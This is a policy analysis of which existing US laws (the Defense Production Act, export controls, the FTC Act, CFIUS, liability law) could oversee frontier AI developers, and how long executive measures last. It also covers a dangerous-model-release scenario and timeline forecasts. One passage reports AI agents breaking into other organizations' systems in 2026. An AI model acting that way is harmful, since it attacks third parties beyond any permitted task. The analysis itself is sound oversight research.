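The bill mentions AI directly only once, in a provision that would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and five other fields affect national defense. A change to section 705 could matter more. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for refusing to give the government information, though either sum is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The bill would also remove the president's power to waive several limits on DPA subsidies during an emergency, which both Biden and Trump have used.

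### Money and the Congressional Review Act

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), the September stopgap law uses this power to bar the White House budget office until 11 December from finishing a rule that would give political appointees more influence over federal grants. A 2023 bill from Democratic senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it in that form. A similar clause could stop Commerce from enforcing a licence requirement on access to chatbots. Spending limits are hard for a president to veto because they are included in bills that keep the government open, but they usually last only as long as the funding does.

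The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new regulations to both houses of Congress, which can cancel them by joint resolution. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. The president can veto it, so nearly all successful resolutions have come soon after a change of president, against regulations of the previous administration.

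An agency can sidestep this procedure, as Commerce did when it never sent Congress its decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The new Congress can probably vote in 2027 on whether to overturn BIS's November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centers, because rules that arrive late in a session get a new review period in the next one. But overturning the rule would also bar BIS from issuing a substantially similar one without a new statute, which would deter members who think the chip controls are too weak.

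The Congressional Review Act exempts rules that apply only to particular parties. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic therefore probably fell outside it.

### Letters, hearings and statutes

Members of Congress reacted to the Anthropic export order within days. CyberScoop (2026) reported skepticism and caution on Capitol Hill, where several Democrats suspected that the administration had other motives. On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about his legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the order, the review process and the criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They wrote that the order appeared to be a "significant new application" of export controls with consequences for other AI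 developers.

Lutnick lifted the order twelve days later, but there is no evidence that the letter influenced him. He was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and he had no duty to answer a letter from four members of Congress.

At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Outsiders would have found this hard to learn without the hearing. The lack of review could matter in a future lawsuit, because the emerging-technology provision that Commerce cited calls for an interagency process. Kessler could reply that the process applies to identifying the technology and not to each order.

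Congress can also pass a law that settles whether the executive has a power. In 2024 it gave the government authority over TikTok that courts had found IEEPA did not provide. The Remote Access Security Act would do something similar for Commerce's control of cloud services. Other bills would limit the executive. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would make Commerce notify Congress before licensing the sale of advanced chips to China, so that Congress could block the sale. Because of *Chadha*, Congress would still need a joint resolution to block a sale, and the president could veto it.

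### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported the next day that they had 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided. They would need about 13 Republican senators to override a veto, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Trump can therefore probably keep any emergency he wants in force.

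Democrats will chair committees, which can issue subpoenas. In June, Liccardo could only ask his question in a letter, but a committee could pursue it by subpoenaing Commerce's records on Anthropic. Democratic leaders can also schedule votes on emergencies in the House, where Republicans had blocked them.

Democrats will have the most leverage over laws that expire. Either house can let the DPA lapse by not passing a renewal, which would leave Trump with nothing to veto. If the outgoing Congress extends the Act only into early 2027, Democrats could ask for limits on its use against AI companies in exchange for renewing it again. A five-year renewal passed in December would remove that opportunity.

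### Whether sunsets force oversight

The best evidence for sunsets is from 1953, when the DPA came up for renewal. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress dropped the powers to requisition property, fix wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit. It let presidents keep the powers it still thought useful. The unanimous committee vote in April 2026 also suggests that a deadline can get members of both parties to work on details they would otherwise ignore.

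The last three extensions of the Defense Production Act changed little besides the expiration date, and members had few chances to debate the Act because each extension was part of a much larger bill. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a short extension can give members more time to consider changes, while one of five or six years takes less legislative work. So far, Congress has not used the extra time to pass a new law.

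Sunsets can also interrupt useful work. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It lapsed during the autumn 2025 shutdown and again in early 2026, and it now expires on 11 December, the same day as the DPA. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, called Gold Eagle, depends on those protections. In their plea to Congress, industry groups presented it as an answer to AI-assisted hacking. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they want the protections extended to 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held out for free-speech changes. His supporters could call this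 oversight, since he is using a deadline to get a debate, but companies face uncertainty in the meantime.

Letting a law expire does not always restrain the president. When the Defense Production Act expired before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush ordered agencies to prioritize military contracts under other statutes. The Export Administration Act expired in 1994, and except for a short revival, presidents kept its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act until Congress replaced the expired law in 2018. Congress had less control over exports than if it had renewed the law with conditions.

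A sunset on AI powers would work best if it came after a few years, left existing safety work untouched and fell when Congress had time for a separate vote. The yearly renewal of emergencies is a much weaker check, because the person who wants the power can renew it. The power that Commerce used against Anthropic has no expiry date, so Congress never has to vote to keep it.

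## How long rules made only by the executive last

Most rules that the executive makes on its own have no expiry date, so they last until a president, an agency or a court ends them. In 2008, Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, described one of Bush's orders as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with," according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents usually leave such rules in place, but AI rules have been less durable than most.

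### What the research finds

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis to study executive orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates the risk that a president will revoke an order at a given time if it has lasted until then. Thrower tested factors that are fixed when a president signs the order, such as which party controls Congress at the time, and factors that can change later, such as whether the current president belongs to a different party from the president who signed it.

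The available figures come from a weak source, Knowt's unsigned study notes *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*. According to the notes, presidents revoked 25% of the executive orders studied. The risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders signed when the other party controlled at least part of Congress, perhaps because such orders tend to be more moderate. It was 30% lower for orders resting on a recent statute and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy.

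These effects are less certain than they look. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* repeated the analysis and found errors, including 65 orders whose revocation the data attributed to the wrong president. One Reagan order of 1986, which revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders, accounted for about 23% of all revocations. Correcting the errors changed the results little, but adding or removing control variables could make almost any of the main effects grow, vanish or reverse. The most reliable predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one in office.

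Lowande and Poznansky also estimated the chance that a president revokes an order in the term after the one in which it was signed. The average was about 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 6.6 points lower for orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff, since revoking such an order often changes little.

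Presidents also weaken orders without revoking them. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%, with some overlap. They were less likely to alter orders when they were unpopular or faced a hostile Congress.

New presidents have begun revoking their predecessors' executive orders faster. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In January and February 2025, Trump revoked 91 of Biden's, 67 of them in one order, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Survival rates from earlier decades may therefore overstate how long an AI order signed today will last.

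### Eleven technology rules since 2015

The table covers US measures on AI, computing or online services that the executive branch or a federal commission issued from 2015 onward under existing laws. It includes only measures that officials could withdraw without a vote of Congress and that were still in place when the White House next changed party. For measures still in force, months are counted to 4 December 2026.

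| Measure | Main target | Start | End or present state | Months | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality rules | Domestic companies | 12 June 2015 | 11 June 2018 | 36 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under Trump |
| Executive Order 13859, on AI leadership | Government agencies | 11 February 2019 | Apparently in force | 93 | |
| ICTS order | Foreign rivals | 15 May 2019 | In force | 90 | |
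| TikTok and WeChat orders | Foreign rivals | 6 August 2020 | 9 June 2021 | 10 | Biden |
| Executive Order 13960, on AI in government | Government agencies | 3 December 2020 | Apparently in force | 72 | |
| Cloud-identification order | Foreign rivals | 19 January 2021 | Apparently in force, without a final rule | 70 | |
| October 2022 chip controls | Foreign rivals | 7 October 2022 | In force, amended | 49 | |
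| Executive Order 14110 | Domestic companies | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 14 | Trump |
| Memo on federal use of AI | Government agencies | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 12 | White House budget office under Trump |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Foreign rivals | 13 January 2025 | Unenforced from 13 May 2025 | 4 | Commerce under Trump |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Foreign rivals | 17 March 2025 | Apparently in force | 20 | |

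Officials reversed five of the 11 rules (45%) within a year of the presidency changing parties. The five include the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. They are counted because the FCC voted to repeal them in December 2017, eleven months after Trump took office, although the repeal did not take effect until June 2018.

The measures have lasted a median of 36 months so far. Six are still running, so the final median could be longer but not shorter. The five that have ended lasted a median of 12 months.

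The sample has only 11 policies, and hand-picking makes it less reliable. Counting the TikTok and WeChat orders separately would raise the reversal rate to 50% and cut the median to 28 months. Adding Biden's 2022 order on digital assets, which Trump revoked in his first week back, would also raise the rate, while adding Treasury's limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI, which Trump kept, would lower it. The table's 45% reversal rate is far above the 11% in Lowande and Poznansky's data, partly because the table covers prominent policies, while their thousands of orders include routine matters such as land transfers.

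An order can also stay in force and have little effect. The cloud-identification order has lasted almost six years, but no cloud company has had to check a customer's identity because of it.

### Foreign rivals and domestic companies

The table gives some support to the idea that security measures aimed at foreign rivals survive while duties on domestic companies do not. Four of the six measures aimed at foreign rivals are still in force, as are two of the three aimed at government agencies. Trump's officials ended both of the measures aimed mainly at domestic companies.

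The two failed measures against foreign rivals each had a particular weakness. Courts had already blocked the TikTok and WeChat prohibitions when Biden withdrew the orders, and the Diffusion Rule restricted sales to about 120 countries that were not adversaries. The government later addressed the same dangers through a 2024 statute on TikTok and the November 2026 chip rule on Chinese companies using chips abroad, so its aims may last longer than any one rule.

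Measures aimed at foreigners also cost American companies money. Nvidia lost sales because of the chip controls, and carmakers selling in the United States have to replace Chinese software. The survival of these measures suggests that a new president will tolerate a considerable burden on business if both parties accept the reason for it.

Biden and Trump have both renewed the 2019 ICTS emergency. Biden's notice of May 2024 (reproduced by Visual Compliance, 2024) and Trump's of May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) both call the threat "unusual and extraordinary" and its possible effects catastrophic. Biden's officials wrote the connected-vehicle rule under the Trump order that declared the emergency. A president has less reason to revoke a rule that carries on his own earlier policy.

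Party differences may explain the domestic cases just as well. Democratic administrations made both of those rules and Trump's officials ended both, so the table has no duty that Republicans imposed on domestic technology companies and a Democrat could have kept or repealed. Sixteen months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed one inviting developers to let the government test their models before release. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, what happens to that testing system could provide the missing comparison.

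### Industry, costs already paid and Congress

Industry opposition probably helped to end the Diffusion Rule, but the October 2022 chip controls survived even though Nvidia had strong reasons to dislike them too. Executive Order 14110's reporting duty would have taken each large developer only a few hundred hours a year, but Trump still revoked the order on his first day, as his party's platform had promised. Opposition from companies seems to matter most when the new president already wants to repeal the rule.

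Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may have less reason to seek its repeal. A carmaker that has already replaced its Chinese software gains little from a repeal that lets a competitor go back to using it. Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had settled into it, but kept the older chip controls, which they had followed since 2022. The net neutrality rules, however, were repealed after three years. Internet providers could stop complying at almost no cost, so the money a company would lose or save by repeal may matter more than how long a rule has been in force.

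Repealing a regulation also takes work. Commerce sent the White House a final rule, expected to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came only in November. By contrast, Trump ended Executive Order 14110 with one line in a list. This difference fits Thrower's view that executive orders are less durable than regulations, although Commerce got much of the effect of a repeal by refusing to enforce the rule.

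Congress can make an executive measure harder to undo by writing it into law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, gave a statutory basis to the kind of research program that Trump's 2019 order had started. A 2022 law required agencies to list their uses of AI, much as his 2020 order had. These laws could help explain why Biden left both orders in place, since revoking them would not have removed the statutory duties. Still, Congress tends to write into law policies that both parties already support, and those would probably have survived anyway.

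The November 2026 chip rule has no such support. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, but then issued the rule without the Act. The law firm also sees signs of disagreement between agencies in BIS's statement that Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. A later administration could therefore withdraw the rule without asking Congress, and might find officials who supported withdrawing it.

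### What a repeal leaves behind

Revoking an order does not undo what agencies and companies did while it was in force. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on the equipment police received. Much of the returned equipment had already been scrapped, and in Michigan the National Guard had destroyed old vehicles in target practice. A new order can also fail to undo an earlier policy. In his first week in office, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed, but it was still open fifteen years later.

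Loosening a control on AI can be harder to reverse than tightening one. A president can cancel a license requirement in a day and restore it as quickly, but chips that reached a Chinese data center in the meantime will stay there, and anyone who downloaded model weights will still have them.

Executive Order 14110 left several things in place:

- **An institute.** The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to carry out much of the order's testing work. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a mission less focused on safety, but it still tests frontier models.
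- **Government practice.** Trump's budget office replaced the 2024 memo on federal use of AI but kept chief AI officers, lists of AI systems, and testing for the uses with the most serious consequences.
- **Information.** Commerce did not have to give back the answers that developers had sent it, though they will soon be too old to say much about current models.
- **A threshold.** California's 2025 law on frontier models applies from 10^26 operations, the same number as Biden's reporting duty, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would use it too.

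The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists after its 2023 executive order on AI, but many reportedly left or lost their jobs in the government cuts of 2025. Rehiring them would take much longer than signing a new order.

It is harder to tell how much the order changed company practice. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, and some of that cooperation continued after the revocation. Both companies had already promised outside testing in voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, three months before the order. They also had their own reasons to continue, since a government test can find a dangerous flaw before customers do. The order probably made testing more regular, but this is hard to confirm because there is no comparable group of companies that it did not affect.

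State net neutrality laws have lasted longer than the federal rules. California and Washington passed their own versions in 2018, after the FCC voted to repeal its 2015 rules, and a federal appeals court let California enforce its law in 2022. The FCC tried to bring back national rules in 2024, but another appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025, leaving the state laws in place. A national internet provider may find it simpler to follow California's rules everywhere, and a frontier AI developer could make the same choice about safety reports.

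## Which oversight tasks existing US law covers and which it does not

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers could not support full licensing of AI hardware, training and release, even though its survey deliberately included powers that officials would probably never use and others that would face serious lawsuits. The survey ranked the powers by likely usefulness and gave a rough estimate in words, such as "reasonably likely", of whether officials would use each one to oversee AI. It did not estimate the odds of winning a lawsuit, because the result would depend on how officials wrote the order. A high rank is therefore little indication of whether a measure would survive in court.

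The Defense Production Act ranked first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal money and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. Those ranked lower were foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, the statutes against biological and chemical weapons, and a program that controls dangerous pathogens.

### How the predictions have held up

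The Institute's predictions were most accurate on export controls. It expected new uses of these controls soon, and the control on model weights, the letter to Anthropic and the November 2026 chip rule all followed. But it expected the First Amendment to be the main legal difficulty, and the argument over the Anthropic letter has instead been mostly about whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

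It also described officials as reasonably likely to use the DPA on AI again. They have threatened to, but no order has followed. The cloud-customer rule under IEEPA was under way in 2024 but later stalled.

The Institute correctly predicted that officials would use federal contracts, but it expected clauses that made developers safer, and the Pentagon's clause removed a developer's own limits. The Institute also suggested that the government could forbid contractors to deal with companies that ignored safety conditions, and thought courts would probably allow this. Hegseth announced a similar ban against Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no statute supported it. A properly drafted contract clause might do better, but the Institute's prediction about the courts now looks optimistic.

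### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

Deception is probably the easier charge against an AI developer. A company that advertises safety tests it never ran has misled its customers. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which may help the FTC by adding to developers' public promises.

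The FTC's authority over unfair practices could reach further. The FTC has argued in a long series of cases that careless data security is an unfair practice. Most of the companies settled and had to adopt better security and accept outside audits. In a few data cases, companies even had to delete models they had built from illegally collected data. The Institute thinks the FTC could seek similar settlements from frontier developers, since it can sue over likely harm and over giving others the means to deceive people. The Institute regards this as a stopgap. The FTC would have to proceed one company at a time, and consumer law is an awkward way to deal with weapons. The AI cases the FTC had brought by 2024 were much smaller, such as one against Automators over exaggerated claims for its AI tools.

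Section 6(b) lets the FTC study an industry and demand confidential business information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Unlike the DPA's survey power, it needs no connection to national defense and does not expire. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The Institute had rated the FTC unlikely to license AI but somewhat likely to help track its development, and an industry-wide inquiry fits that forecast.

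### Liability, hacking law and the Justice Department

Officials often say that ordinary law already makes developers responsible. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, pointed to product-liability law and said developers must test products before release and report problems, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. No general federal statute requires either. Legal experts also doubt that existing product-liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, because legislators did not write them with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

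Product liability, which is mostly state law, makes a seller pay for injuries that a defective product causes. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer would blame the criminal. If the criminal had downloaded the model's weights for free, the developer could also argue that it never sold anything. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, has a different limitation because its central offense is intentionally entering a computer without permission. When AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, it was far from clear that any person had intended it.

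The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the group coordinates criminal and civil cases, recommends priorities, and takes over an earlier AI task force from January. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies who commit fraud. Most of this concerns people who misuse or steal American AI, not developers whose own models go wrong.

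The Department of Justice followed with guidance for companies on 3 December. The nine-page memo "creates no new legal obligations", and the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will ask whether people at the company took part willfully or deliberately looked away, what the company allowed its AI to do, and how managers learn about incidents. A company that finds a problem early and reports it can expect some credit. The memo also cites the controls in the White House accord. This gives the unenforceable accord a little legal weight, because a company that ignored the controls might find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that its own program was serious. Officials presented the guidance as a way to make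 their decisions predictable (Department of Justice, 2026).

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed or a crime has been committed. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout criticizes AI companies for warning of catastrophe while asking for immunity from collusion law, a regulator of their own and an override of state laws. As she points out, ordinary law already gives courts some power over these companies. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the worst accidents, which could cost far more than the company is worth.

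Companies have had little official help in working out which laws apply to them. On 4 November, Emil Michael promised the public list "in the next week or two", The Straits Times reported, but it does not appear to have come out by 4 December. Officials may have included it in the Force's general report, which is due about 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the group. That report is supposed to examine existing statutes, possible steps for Congress and how companies report hacks and jailbreaks, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

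### Foreign investors and a wartime radio law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block or undo them. In 2018 Congress let the committee also review some minority stakes in companies that develop critical technology, partly because the Pentagon had warned in a report that Chinese investors were buying into AI startups. The Institute counted six deals that presidents had blocked since 2012. All six involved Chinese investors, and three concerned chips or chipmaking equipment.

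This review works like a licensing requirement for foreign investment. Because the committee can also negotiate safeguards, it could probably make a developer seeking foreign investors improve its security first. It has no authority over a developer that raises all its money in the United States.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act is far more drastic. Once a president proclaims a war or national emergency, he can close or take control of certain devices if he considers it necessary for national security. The law covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Nearly every computer emits such radiation, and a networked one can help somebody navigate, so the law arguably covers a data center, though its wording fits a radio beacon much better. A judge who applied the major questions doctrine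 could easily reject the broader reading.

### Eight tasks

The estimates of legal risk in this table are rough judgments based on the rulings so far.

| Task | Best existing power | Used on AI? | Legal risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who is training what | DPA section 705 | Yes, in 2024 | Low for one survey, higher for permanent reports | No general federal reporting duty now; the power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
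| Test before release | Voluntary agreements; contract terms for models that agencies buy | Yes | Low | A developer can refuse; officials can demand existing results but probably can't order new tests |
| Block a release | Export-control letter to one company | Yes, on two models already on the market | High | Use by Americans, and weights that a developer publishes |
| Halt a training run | None directly; allocating chips under the DPA comes closest | No | Very high | No statute lets officials stop a run because it is dangerous |
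| Require protection of weights | Export controls on closed weights | Briefly, in the Diffusion Rule | Low to moderate | No such control in force; theft from a server inside the United States |
| Control chips and cloud access | Export controls on chips | Yes, since 2022 | Low for chip sales, higher for remote use | Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States |
| Respond to an incident | Criminal investigation; an export-control letter as an emergency stop | Partly | Moderate to high | No general federal duty to report AI incidents, and no clear power to switch a model off for everyone |
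| Assign liability | State product-liability law, FTC section 5 and anti-hacking law | Yes, mostly in smaller cases | Uncertain | Little effect before harm occurs; intent is hard to prove |

The government is best equipped to control chips and to ask questions. It has the most trouble with the two tasks that would stop a developer. The nearest thing to a halt on training might come from copyright law, which is unrelated to safety. The Institute pointed out that a court could forbid a developer to train on copyrighted books. It estimated that damages in one set of cases could exceed $15 billion, at up to $150,000 for each of more than 100,000 works. It also expected Congress to step in quickly if that happened.

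Congress may find some gaps easier to close than others. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", though he admits this is uncertain.

### A company about to publish a dangerous model

Suppose an American company with no federal contracts has trained a model and will publish its weights in ten days. The company's own tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

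The Commerce Department could use section 705 to demand the test results, if Congress has renewed it. Officials would then know about the danger, but section 705 would not let them stop the upload. An FTC study could also produce the results, but probably too slowly to matter.

The government's voluntary testing system would not help much, because a company could decline to join. And the trigger for testing is hacking ability, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) points out, so a model dangerous only in biology could fall outside the system.

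Several other powers depend on conditions this company doesn't meet. Contract conditions don't bind it, and a supply-chain designation would only warn federal contractors away from a model that others could still download. The foreign-investment committee can act only if there is a foreign investor. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which is hard to identify in a free upload to the whole world, and its exception for informational materials might protect the weights. A DPA order could occupy the company's staff or chips, but the training is finished, and uploading files requires hardly any computing power.

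The remaining options are export controls and the courts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally does not control published software, so it would have to rely on its rule against supporting weapons programs. BIS could send the company an "is-informed" letter under that rule within hours, but the company would argue that it was not helping any particular program and would also raise a First Amendment objection.

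The Justice Department could also ask a judge for an order under the federal law on biological weapons, which lets the government sue to stop anyone from knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization develop such weapons. Nobody has used this law against the maker of a general-purpose tool, and the company could argue that it didn't know any of its users were making weapons. The parallel law on chemical weapons is slightly broader because it also covers "preparation" for the crime.

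The Atomic Energy Act gives the government a clearer way to stop disclosures about nuclear weapons. It forbids disclosing certain data about weapon design and lets the attorney general ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Someone could just as easily upload a copy of the model's weights during a court case.

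A judge might still grant a pause of a few days if the test results were alarming enough, and that would probably be the government's best chance. In theory, a president could also proclaim an emergency and close the company's data center under section 606(c), but an employee could keep the weights on a portable drive.

After publication, the FTC could sue, victims could seek damages, and prosecutors could look for willful blindness. The company might also face penalties under state law, but none of these actions would retrieve the published files.

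In practice, officials would probably call the company first. The Information reported that Michael threatened to use export controls on developers that don't cooperate. That threat would frighten a company that also sells access to other models abroad, but a company that only publishes weights has much less to lose.

### Protecting the weights from thieves

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues for treating the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The economic reasoning is sound, because a company that loses its model weights to a foreign government bears only part of the damage and so will probably spend too little on preventing the theft. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies.

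A president could do a good deal without Congress. Agencies can warn companies about attacks and write security terms into their contracts, and competitors could agree on a common security standard under the Defense Production Act's antitrust protection. Section 703 of the same Act lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service and pay them more, although that power is among those about to expire.

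Forcing an unwilling company to improve its security is harder. Export controls apply when a company sends weights abroad or shows them to foreign staff, but a company has not exported anything if a hacker steals its weights within the United States. BIS could address the problem indirectly by putting closed weights back on the control list and letting foreign employees work with them only at companies that meet a security standard. Frontier developers employ enough foreign researchers to make that a real threat, but like the June letter, it might shut out people needed for repairs. A more direct option is a statute like the one Wiblin suggests, which would make companies secure their weights before they train anything more powerful. That would tie security to the training run, where existing law is weakest.

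## When short timelines justify relying on existing powers

"Short timelines" is the belief that AI able to transform the economy or cause a catastrophe is likely within a few years. People who hold it often conclude that governments can't afford to wait for legislation. Their case for using existing powers has three premises:

- AI may create a severe danger before Congress can pass a statute and agencies can put it into effect.
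- Officials can use existing powers within days or months.
- A measure that lasts only two years is good enough if the danger falls within those two years.

The claim that the government can use existing powers quickly is the easiest to defend. The Commerce Department sent its Defense Production Act survey to AI developers about three months after President Biden ordered it. According to Stan, Emil Michael says Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model, but nobody has independently confirmed Michael's account.

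The claim that two years is enough is weaker. A rule that works by delaying a dangerous model may only postpone the danger until the rule ends. The delay helps if someone uses it to pass a statute, secure model weights or learn how to control such systems.

The argument also requires that existing powers apply to the danger. The shortest forecasts concern AI that speeds up AI research inside a company, before any customer sees the result, and existing US law hardly covers that stage. Short timelines therefore make a better case for demanding information and controlling chips than for trying to stop a developer with an export-control letter.

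### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

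Their biggest reason was a study by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the study found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in its research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

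Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the influential forecasts rely too heavily on tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has evidence for both sides. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast progress, but the agents still failed at most of these tasks on their own. Naam uses little Anthropic data and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

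In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when things take longer.

These estimates can change quickly. Less than three months before their November update, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model implied a probability below 4% for the pace of progress they now infer.

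### Counting months of protection

A simple illustrative model, with round guesses as inputs, can show which assumptions matter. It starts in December 2026 and calculates the expected number of months a measure is in force.

An executive rule starts in month 3. There is a 30% chance that a court strikes it down in month 9. Otherwise it ends in month 25, January 2029, when the next president takes office. A statute has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, it starts in month 24 and stays in force.

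Over a 24-month window, a rule gives 21 months of protection if it survives in court and six if it loses. With a 70% chance of survival, the expected total is 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 6, or 16.5 months. The statute gives none, because it would only just be starting. Over 120 months, the expected total is 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 6, or 17.2 months, for the rule and 0.4 × 96, or 38.4 months, for the statute. The statute's expected total overtakes the rule's at 67 months, about five and a half years.

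Changing one assumption at a time gives these expected months:

| Assumption changed | Rule, 24 months | Statute, 24 months | Rule, 120 months | Statute, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 0 | 17.2 | 38.4 |
| 60% chance of defeat in court | 12.0 | 0 | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| Rule starts in month 12, any defeat comes in month 18 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.9 | 38.4 |
| 55% chance that the next president keeps the rule for a four-year term | 16.5 | 0 | 35.7 | 38.4 |
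| 15% chance that the statute passes | 16.5 | 0 | 17.2 | 14.4 |
| Statute starts in month 12 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 43.2 |

Over two years, the rule gives more protection in every row. Even a rule that was certain to lose in court in month 9 would give six months of protection. The model counts those months of unlawful enforcement as a gain, which is troubling.

Over ten years, the result depends heavily on what the next president does. The base case assumes that the rule always ends in January 2029, but within a year of a change of party, officials had reversed only 45% of the technology rules examined earlier. If there is a 55% chance that the next president keeps the rule, it does almost as well as the statute.

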